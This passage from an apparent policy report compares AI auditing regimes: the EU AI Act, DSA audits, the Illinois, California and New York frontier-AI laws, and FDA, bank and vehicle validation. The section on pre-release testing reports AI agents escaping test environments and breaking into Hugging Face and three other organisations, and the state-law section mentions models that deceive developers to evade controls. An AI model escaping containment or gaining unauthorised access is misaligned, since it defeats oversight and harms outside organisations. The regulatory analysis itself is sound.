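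This arrangement no longer covers machinery. The Omnibus moved machinery to the part of Annex I where most of the Act doesn't apply directly, and requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where other product laws protect people well enough that it can limit the Act's own requirements.

### Delayed rules, standards and assessors

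The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for products. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later Annex III date covers AI used in employment, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

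In the law's preamble, the legislators attribute the delay to late standards and the late creation of national authorities and assessment frameworks. The Commission had originally asked the standards organisations to finish by April 2025. In July 2026 the legislators still described the standards as delayed and told the Commission to have them and other guidance ready in time for the new dates.

Assessors are also behind schedule. Under the Act, a notified body must be designated for the specific kind of AI it assesses, and the Omnibus adds a list of codes for these designations. Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition each have a code, and other codes cover the technology, including generative AI and agents. A body competent to assess software for X-ray images may therefore lack the designation to assess a chatbot that advises patients.

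It is uncertain how many bodies will be ready. Taylor (2025) reports in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, warned the Commission about a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices. In response to such problems, the Omnibus lets existing product assessors check high-risk AI before they are designated under the AI Act, if their earlier approval covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028, six months before the product rules start, so the arrangement mostly helps manufacturers that seek approval early.

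### Outside evaluation of general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build with them. Its strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but doesn't have to use an outside evaluator.

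The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, requires more of developers that sign its chapter on safety and security. They promise to have independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise and good information security, and developers must give them enough access, information and time. After releasing a model, developers must also give independent evaluators free access to it for further research on its risks.

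The requirement for outside testing before release has two main exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. This makes sense for a small update, but the developer itself makes the comparison. A developer can also skip outside evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

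By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the promise on outside evaluation. Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but it can argue that its own tests are enough.

According to the Omnibus preamble, codes of practice also have "limited legal effect", and following one doesn't create a presumption of conformity. To explain how it complies, a developer can rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate, but the Commission can still disagree.

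The Commission can also evaluate models itself. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it has had this power since 2 August 2026, along with powers to restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can evaluate a model when the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or to investigate systemic risks. It may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and may request access to the model through an interface or to its source code.

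This is optional testing by a regulator, and no developer has to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They can't examine every version of every leading model, though they could examine a few thoroughly, particularly with hired experts.

### Does the Act cover testing before release?

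The Commission's first enforcement effort has raised the question whether the Act applies to models inside the laboratory. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin also quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, as saying in October that the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She didn't name the companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies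 as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the legal difficulty is whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those developers are based. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the incidents fall outside the Act because they happened during tests. The Omnibus amended other parts of Article 2 in July but did not change this exclusion.

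One reply is that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real organisations. But the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned these break-ins. A stronger reply is that a developer that puts a model on the market must have assessed its systemic risks, mostly before release. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the Commission would be enforcing a duty attached to the released model, and the events in the laboratory would be evidence of how the developer carried out that duty.

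That argument is strongest if the company later released the model or a closely related one, and much weaker if the model never leaves the company. If the Commission loses on this point, a developer could run its most capable model internally for months with no duty under the Act to let an outsider evaluate it, even though such use carries the risks that GovAI wants embedded assessors to examine.

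### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to those the Commission designates as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, the companies that run them must pay for an independent audit of each at least once a year.

The auditor checks whether the company complied with the DSA's obligations and with any codes of conduct it joined. The obligations include handling reports of illegal content, explaining how recommendation algorithms work, and assessing and reducing systemic risks such as threats to elections or to children. This is a compliance audit, but the auditor often has to look at outputs to determine whether the company complied.

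Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets out how the audit is done. The auditor must reach its conclusions with reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels used in accountancy. The company describes its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. It must give the auditor access to the data, staff, premises and systems the audit requires. The auditor assesses the controls, analyses the data and runs tests, which can include experiments on algorithms, particularly where other evidence leaves doubts.

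For example, a very large platform must offer at least one version of its recommendations that doesn't use profiling. An auditor could create two accounts, watch football on one and cookery on the other, and switch profiling off on both. If the first account still gets mostly football, the option probably doesn't work. To check moderation, the auditor could take 1,000 posts that an algorithm removed and ask trained reviewers to judge them again. If the company reported an error rate of 2% and the reviewers find 8%, its public report is wrong. The company would have met that reporting duty with the same algorithm if it had reported 8%.

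The overall opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A negative conclusion about any one obligation makes the whole opinion negative. If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must include recommendations, and the company has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry them out or why it won't. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but can remove confidential information.

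The first reports became public in late November 2024, and several gave negative opinions. Their auditors were more candid than those in New York, one of whom seems never to have failed anyone. But the overall opinion is the same for a company that missed one technical duty and one that ignored most of the law, so a reader has to read the individual conclusions to tell them apart. Some auditors also declined to judge important obligations that the Commission was already investigating.

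The DSA's first fine is also hard to credit to the audits. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. It had opened that investigation in December 2023, before any company had completed an audit. The audits may have led to less public corrections, which outsiders would struggle to trace.

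Researchers had doubts about the design before the first reports appeared. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that platforms could capture the auditors they pay. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), Terzis, Veale and Gaumann worried that large professional-services firms would dominate the work and define what an audit is. The use of company benchmarks adds to these concerns, because the DSA's requirement of "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks is so general that whoever decides how to measure compliance has a great deal of influence over the result.

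### ChatGPT's first audit

The European Commission announced ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, describes it as the first AI chatbot to come under these rules. Google Search and Microsoft's Bing have been designated since 2023, so DSA audits could already cover the AI answers built into them.

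The Commission treated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. They write that the search function must now undergo independent audits as well as risk assessments. They expect many questions to be answered only as supervision proceeds, including how to treat answers that ChatGPT writes without searching the web. The auditor will need to know which answers to test, even though a user who asks about a voting deadline may not notice whether ChatGPT searched.

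Stanciuc gives the end of November 2026 as the deadline for compliance. The DSA normally allows four months from notification, which would put the deadline at the end of December. If OpenAI followed the same timetable as the first platforms, it would receive its first audit report about a year later and could publish it as late as early 2028.

That report could also matter for the AI Act. The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that are part of very large platforms and search engines. Its preamble makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing these systems, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act later. But the preamble allows officials to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the auditor found signs that ChatGPT breached the AI Act,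 the AI Office might need OpenAI's consent to use any evidence that the company had removed from the published report.

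## What must developers of the most capable models have audited under US state law?

Only Illinois requires each of the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor, who must check every year whether the developer follows its own published safety plan. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, so no developer has been through such an audit yet. California and New York require similar plans but no audit. California also passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires any company to hire one.

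### What the three states have in common

California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

All three laws cover "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Later training counts towards the total, so a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and another 2 × 10²⁵ to refine exceeds the threshold in these laws. The main duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A typical maker of hiring tools would be far below both the training and revenue thresholds.

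Law firms have described New York's thresholds differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a Skadden client memo by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, adds a minimum computing cost of $100 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same thresholds for all three states, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also says that Illinois closely tracks New York's Act as amended. Skadden's figure probably comes from the version before the amendment.

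Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, its plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and what it does then, but the states let the developer choose both.

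| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

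All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. But few incidents qualify as "critical". Under the Illinois definition, an incident must involve either death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 caused no known injuries. OpenAI would probably have had to report such a break-in only if the agent had deceived the company outside a test designed to provoke deception.

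The closest California and New York come to requiring an audit is making developers describe, in their frameworks, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and their defences against those risks. Latham & Watkins call this a self-described policy commitment. Developers must do what they commit to in the framework, but they can commit to very little.

### When the Illinois audit starts and what it covers

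The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the official copy of the Illinois law, gives an effective date of 1 January 2027 in its last section. Only the framework and audit requirements start in 2028. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, tells clients that the law goes into effect on 1 January 2028. A large developer that relied on Cooley's date could miss a year of incident reports. It would also have no disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency, and the agency can charge $1,000 a day for that.

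A company that becomes a large frontier developer after the start date has 90 days before the audit duty applies to it. The Act requires developers to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or later. Because the framework duty starts on the same day as the audit duty, an auditor who begins work in January 2028 will have almost no record of compliance with Illinois law to examine, though most developers will have had a California framework for two years by then.

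Law firms also disagree about how much the auditor must check. Cooley, Latham & Watkins, and Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) limits the audit to the section on frameworks, and Wilson Sonsini reads the Act in much the same way.

The text supports the narrower reading. It requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which covers the framework, the reports developers publish with each new model, the summaries of internal-use risks they send to the state, and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting is in Section 15 and whistleblower protection is in Section 20. A developer that took three weeks to report an incident would break the law, but the auditor would have no duty to mention the delay.

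Section 17 gives some support to the broader reading. It lets a developer follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the Illinois rules, provided that standard requires audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting, on terms at least as strict as the Act's. This suggests that some of the drafters thought the Illinois audit covered incident reports too. A court would probably still give more weight to the sentence that creates the audit duty. A cautious developer could avoid the question by paying for an audit of its compliance with the whole Act.

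Even on the narrower reading, the audit covers models the public never sees. The framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The auditor then checks whether the developer did what it promised. By contrast, the EU's AI Act may not apply to a model that stays inside the company.

### Who can do the audit

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses the auditor, without needing a state body's approval, and pays a fee that can't depend on the result.

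Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first. Accountants and compliance consultants may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or be too close to the developers. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, calculated in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* that the field had about a year and a half to build the expertise before the 2028 start.

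The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally refers to the rules for auditing financial statements. AI safety has no equivalent rules, so the first auditors will largely have to decide for themselves what a proper audit involves.

Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. To protect its secrets, the developer can make them read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. An auditor working under those limits could later struggle to show how it reached its conclusions.

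### What the report contains and who sees it

The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section. It must describe any material deviations, the reasons for them and how the developer could improve. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The auditor must name the people who did the work, disclose any conflicts of interest, explain its methods and say what kind of information it reviewed. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

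The Act doesn't define substantial compliance or set a level of assurance. It therefore seems possible for an auditor to give only limited assurance.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redactions protect. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

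DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. Even if officials ask for it, the developer can give them the redacted version. But the Act exempts full reports held by the state from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during an investigation. Unless officials obtain the full report, the developer decides what they can read about its own failings, and they have to judge from the stated reasons whether the redactions were justified.

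The Illinois General Assembly set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit done, to publish a required document or to follow the developer's own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. For the smallest company covered, with revenue just over $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers the share is far smaller. Still, a bad audit has more serious legal consequences than under New York City's law, which has no pass mark. If an auditor in Illinois reports that a developer ignored its framework, the attorney general can sue over that violation.

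### How a developer could pass without an output test

Suppose a developer's framework promises that, before each release, staff will ask the new model 200 questions about making a dangerous virus. If experts judge more than 60 of the answers useful to an attacker, the developer will add stronger filters. Either way, a senior manager must approve the release. Experts judge 45 of the new model's answers useful to an attacker, the manager approves the release and the developer publishes a summary.

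The auditor reads the test record, the approval and the summary, without having to ask the model any questions, and reports that the developer substantially complied. But the staff tested the model without web search, which paying customers have. With web search, the model would have given 120 useful answers. The framework doesn't mention web search, so the auditor has no deviation to report.

A second developer sets its limit at 20 useful answers, and its model gives 15, even with web search. The manager is on holiday, and the release goes ahead without her approval. The auditor would probably report a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million, although this model is much safer than the first developer's. A developer can reduce its legal risk by making fewer and vaguer promises, as long as it covers the ten subjects the Act lists.

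An Illinois audit could still include tests of outputs. If the framework promises that outsiders will test each model, the auditor has to check that they did. The section under audit also bans misleading statements, which may give the auditor a reason to test the model directly. If a developer claims publicly that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons, the auditor could check this most directly by sending the model some requests. But the ban doesn't apply to statements that the developer made reasonably and in good faith, so an auditor might accept the developer's own test results.

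The Illinois law requires a large developer to publish summaries of its own risk assessments by the time it releases a model. Nobody has to approve the release, and the yearly audit isn't tied to it. Some press coverage made the law sound much stronger. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) reported that it forces the largest AI companies to prove their systems are safe before the public can use them. The headline of Zimmermann (2026), *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, is more accurate, but the law requires an audit of the company, and the auditor might not examine any model.

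### California's rules for auditors

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 requires certain auditors to register. Neither law requires companies to hire these auditors, although readers could easily assume so, especially when articles list the two beside the Illinois law. Section 8898.4 of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit in order to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. A later California law could require audits, and the rules for auditors would already be in place.

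Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and a procedure for suspending or removing them by 1 January 2028. It must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems in operation, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. An IVO can accept market-rate fees from those companies, but not fees that depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

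The 2028 deadline is for the criteria, so the first designations may come later. Each IVO must report yearly on its methods and funding, starting at least 12 months after its designation. The enacted law does not create a state commission on AI standards and safety, although GovBuddy's summary describes one. *SB 813*, an analysis of an earlier version by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows where the idea came from.

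AB 1405 applies to more auditors but requires less of them. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The law defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measures how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice would probably not need to register. An auditor who checks compliance with the Illinois Act probably wouldn't either, because "state law" seems to mean California law.

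To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits its contact details, any certifications, its standard procedures, a list of the California laws it audits under and a description of its services in up to 500 words. The law doesn't require an examination or minimum experience, and the registry must include a disclaimer that the state doesn't endorse any auditor.

The rules on conduct are stricter. A registered auditor can't audit its own work or have an interest in the auditee that could impair its judgment. It can't assign anyone who has worked on the audited matter for the auditee in the past 12 months. Nobody may seek a job with the auditee during the audit. An earlier draft would have banned such moves for a year afterwards. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

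The auditor's report must disclose the limits of the work, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in access. These disclosures would be useful to outsiders, but AB 1405 only requires the auditor to give the report to the auditee and doesn't require anyone to publish it. People can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general, but the law sets no fine of its own.

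### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 also sets how much weight an audit carries in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. If the auditor followed a standard identified under the law, the fact that the audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Suppose an AI agent empties a customer's bank account and the customer sues the developer for negligence. The developer could point to the audit as evidence that it took reasonable care. The customer could reply that the auditor only checked whether the developer had a procedure for testing agents, not how the agent handles payments. The court would weigh both arguments, so hiring an auditor gives a developer some help in court but no immunity. A developer that never hired one doesn't automatically lose.

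The Illinois Act has no equivalent rule. It gives private citizens no right to sue over violations but leaves their rights under other laws intact, so an injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. Cooley warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. This risk gives developers a reason to redact heavily.

### A new profession or a paper check?

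Supporters compare AI auditors to the accounting firms that check company finances. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the bills, argues in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that auditors would stake their reputations on their reports. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and then collapsed. Virginia, the third state in the title, has only ordered a study of how to license such auditors. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who sees the California laws as a first step and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

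The comparison with accounting is weak because financial auditors check a company's books against detailed rules that the company didn't write, while in Illinois the developer writes most of what the auditor checks it against. Arthur Andersen's fate is also mixed evidence, since the firm had a lot to lose and approved the books anyway.

Business groups have mostly objected to the lack of standards. Citizen Portal, which covers public meetings, reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called a draft of AB 1405 "premature" and warned that a registry without clear standards would "breed distrust". WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* quotes Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google and Amazon, who said the Illinois bill would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". But Zimmermann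 reports that two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed.

Bennett's point about standards is a good one. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognized standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which allows for the possibility that they may not be. But people rarely write standards until they have a reason to, and Illinois now requires a few wealthy developers to buy an audit every year. So these laws will probably create an auditing profession. As the laws are written, auditors could make a living by checking documents alone. Whether they also test models will depend on what developers promise in their frameworks and what the first auditors insist on.

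### Could the Illinois audit be struck down or replaced?

The Illinois bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to the law firm Akerman, but the federal government has opposed much state regulation of AI. In July 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that the federal government had not challenged the California or New York laws, but thought the audit duty might make the Illinois Act more vulnerable to a challenge. No lawsuit against the Act or amendment to it has been publicly reported since then. The Act's severability clause is meant to keep the rest of it in force if a court strikes down the audit duty.

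A federal standard could also replace the state audit without a lawsuit. If the Illinois agency designates a federal standard as equivalent, a developer can choose to follow it instead, and violating it then counts as violating the Illinois Act. The standard would have to include independent audits at least as strict as the state's. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier AI would not qualify because it set up only a voluntary government review of new models.

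## Who validates AI outputs in regulated industries and under court orders?

Hospitals, banks, insurers and carmakers used predictive software long before any state passed a law on AI, and their regulators mostly apply older rules to it. In the United States, these rules seldom require a company to hire an outside auditor. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical AI itself, mainly by reading the maker's test results. Bank regulators accept validation by a bank's own staff, and carmakers certify their own vehicles. The most detailed American example of an outsider checking outputs against a numerical pass mark comes from a lawsuit that the Justice Department and Meta settled in 2022.

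| Field | Who tests | What they test | When | Is an outsider compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | The maker, and the FDA reviews the results | Accuracy for the intended use | Before sale | Yes, the regulator, unless the software is exempt |
| Bank models, US | Bank staff or a consultant | The design, and predictions against results | Usually before first use, then during use | No |
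| Automated home valuations, US | The lender | A random sample of valuations | During use | No |
| Insurance models, Colorado | The insurer | Unfair discrimination | During use | No |
| Cars under UN rules | The maker and an approved testing body | Driving in set situations, and the maker's safety procedures | Before sale | Yes |
| Cars, US | The maker | Compliance with federal safety standards | Before sale | No |
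| Children's chatbots, California | The operator, and an auditor checks its controls | Risks to children | Tests before release, audits from 2029 | Yes, for the audit |
| Meta's housing ads | Meta, and a reviewer recalculated the results | Who saw each ad | Every four months during use | Yes, until June 2026 |

### Medical devices

In the United States, the maker of software that marks suspected tumours on scans applies to the FDA, rather than to a notified body as in the EU. Most AI devices go through 510(k) review, in which the maker shows that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device go through "De Novo" review, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI/ML SaMD Guidance*, a technology vendor's overview, cites a Reuters count of 1,357 authorised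 AI-enabled devices as of February 2026.

The maker tests the software, and FDA reviewers examine the study's design and results and can ask for more. The FDA doesn't normally run the software itself. For some devices, the maker can choose to have an accredited outside firm do the first review.

Suppose the maker tests its software on 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a tumour. The software finds 90 of the tumours and wrongly marks 45 of the 900 healthy scans, so its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%. But 20 of the tumours are in dense tissue, and the software finds only 12 of those, or 60%. A reviewer who saw only the overall figures would not know that the software often misses tumours in dense tissue.

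The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, addresses this problem. It recommends that makers test on data they didn't use for training and report results for relevant groups of patients. It also includes advice on testing how people use the device and an example of a "model card", which summarises a model for its users. *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, adds that the agency increasingly expects makers to monitor performance after release, because a model can get worse as patients or equipment change. The FDA's recommendations aren't binding. In early 2026 the final version was still on the agency's list of planned guidance, in the second of two priority groups.

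Updates are harder for this system to handle, because a significant change normally needs a new application and a maker may want to retrain its model every few months. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can describe in its application the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised this plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that makers can use such plans in all three routes, but that a change outside the plan can still trigger a new application.

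The tumour software's plan might let the maker retrain it on new scans and release the new version only if sensitivity stays at or above 90% on a fixed set of test cases. The FDA would review that rule once, and the maker would then run every later test and decide whether the new version had passed. This is sensible for small improvements, but it means the outside reviewer checks the testing plan rather than the outputs that patients depend on.

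Under a 2016 federal law, certain programs that support doctors' decisions don't need FDA review if the doctor can see the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely on it. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of the exemption. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency may now choose not to enforce the rules against some tools that make a diagnostic recommendation, if a healthcare provider is involved. These tools still can't analyse the underlying medical image, and must base their recommendations on well-understood and accepted sources.

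A general-purpose chatbot can also fall outside the FDA's rules, because whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. Someone who asks such a chatbot about a lump may therefore get an answer that no regulator has reviewed, even though the FDA has reviewed the software that later reads their scan.

### Banks' own models

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to price risk and to spot money laundering. For 15 years the main American guidance on checking these models was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter from the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. Two other bank regulators adopted the same text, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency in its *Model Risk Management* (2026). Many descriptions of AI auditing still cite SR 11-7 as a rule that requires independent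 validation.

This guidance has never required validators to come from outside the bank. SR 11-7 called for a degree of independence between the people who validated a model and those who built or used it, which a bank could achieve by having them report to different managers. The new text puts even less weight on organisational structure and bases the quality of validation on the "rigor and effectiveness of the review" instead. It keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticise a model and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. These experts can be colleagues of the developers, in which case even a good review is a first-party check.

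A proper validation can still be demanding. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default. The validators first examine the model's assumptions and data. They then compare its predictions with what happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. If 5% defaulted, they may tell the bank to adjust or rebuild the model. The validators have an advantage over most outside auditors because the bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use a model before it is validated, ideally with limits.

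A bank may know much less about a model it buys than about one it builds, because vendors often keep their code, data or methods secret. The Federal Reserve considers it important to validate these products and lets the bank use "either internal or outside parties" to do so. A bank that hires a consultant remains responsible for overseeing the work.

The guidance is not binding and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can act if poor handling of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. It also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing, so banks currently have less detailed federal advice on validating a customer chatbot than on validating a conventional credit score. Banks are expected to choose suitable controls for these newer systems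 under their general risk management. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

### Home valuations and insurance

Mortgage lenders have a firmer duty when they rely on software to estimate a home's value. Since October 2025, a rule from six federal agencies has required them to have controls that ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, guard against manipulated data and conflicts of interest, include random sample testing, and comply with nondiscrimination law.

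A lender could meet the testing requirement by picking 200 recent valuations and comparing them with the homes' sale prices. If the software's valuations averaged 3% too high in one district and 9% too low in another, the lender would have to consider why. But the rule doesn't set a sample size or a maximum error, and the lender can do the test itself.

In Colorado, a 2021 law, SB 21-169, bans insurers from using outside consumer data, such as credit histories, or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other characteristics. The state's insurance regulator issued governance rules for life insurers in 2023 and extended them to car and health insurers in 2025. Insurers must document how they test and oversee their models, and report to the regulator. A separate 2023 draft rule set out how life insurers would calculate racial gaps by estimating applicants'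 race from their names and addresses. Here, likewise, insurers may hire a consultant for any of this work under the rules or the draft, but don't have to.

### Cars

Countries that follow the UN's vehicle rules, including EU members, Britain and Japan, require approval before a maker can sell a new type of car. The maker applies to a national authority, which usually relies on a designated testing body called a technical service. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. Under this regulation, assessors examine the maker's safety procedures and documents, and test how the car behaves in set situations, such as when another vehicle cuts in front of it. The assessment combines an output audit with a compliance audit.

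American carmakers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and don't need approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can buy cars and test them, investigate defects and order recalls. If a car's software fails to recognise a stopped lorry, a technical service in Europe might discover this on a test track, while the American agency might first hear of it after a crash. But a test track covers only a limited number of situations, and approval can't show how the software will perform in all the others.

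### Chatbots that talk to children

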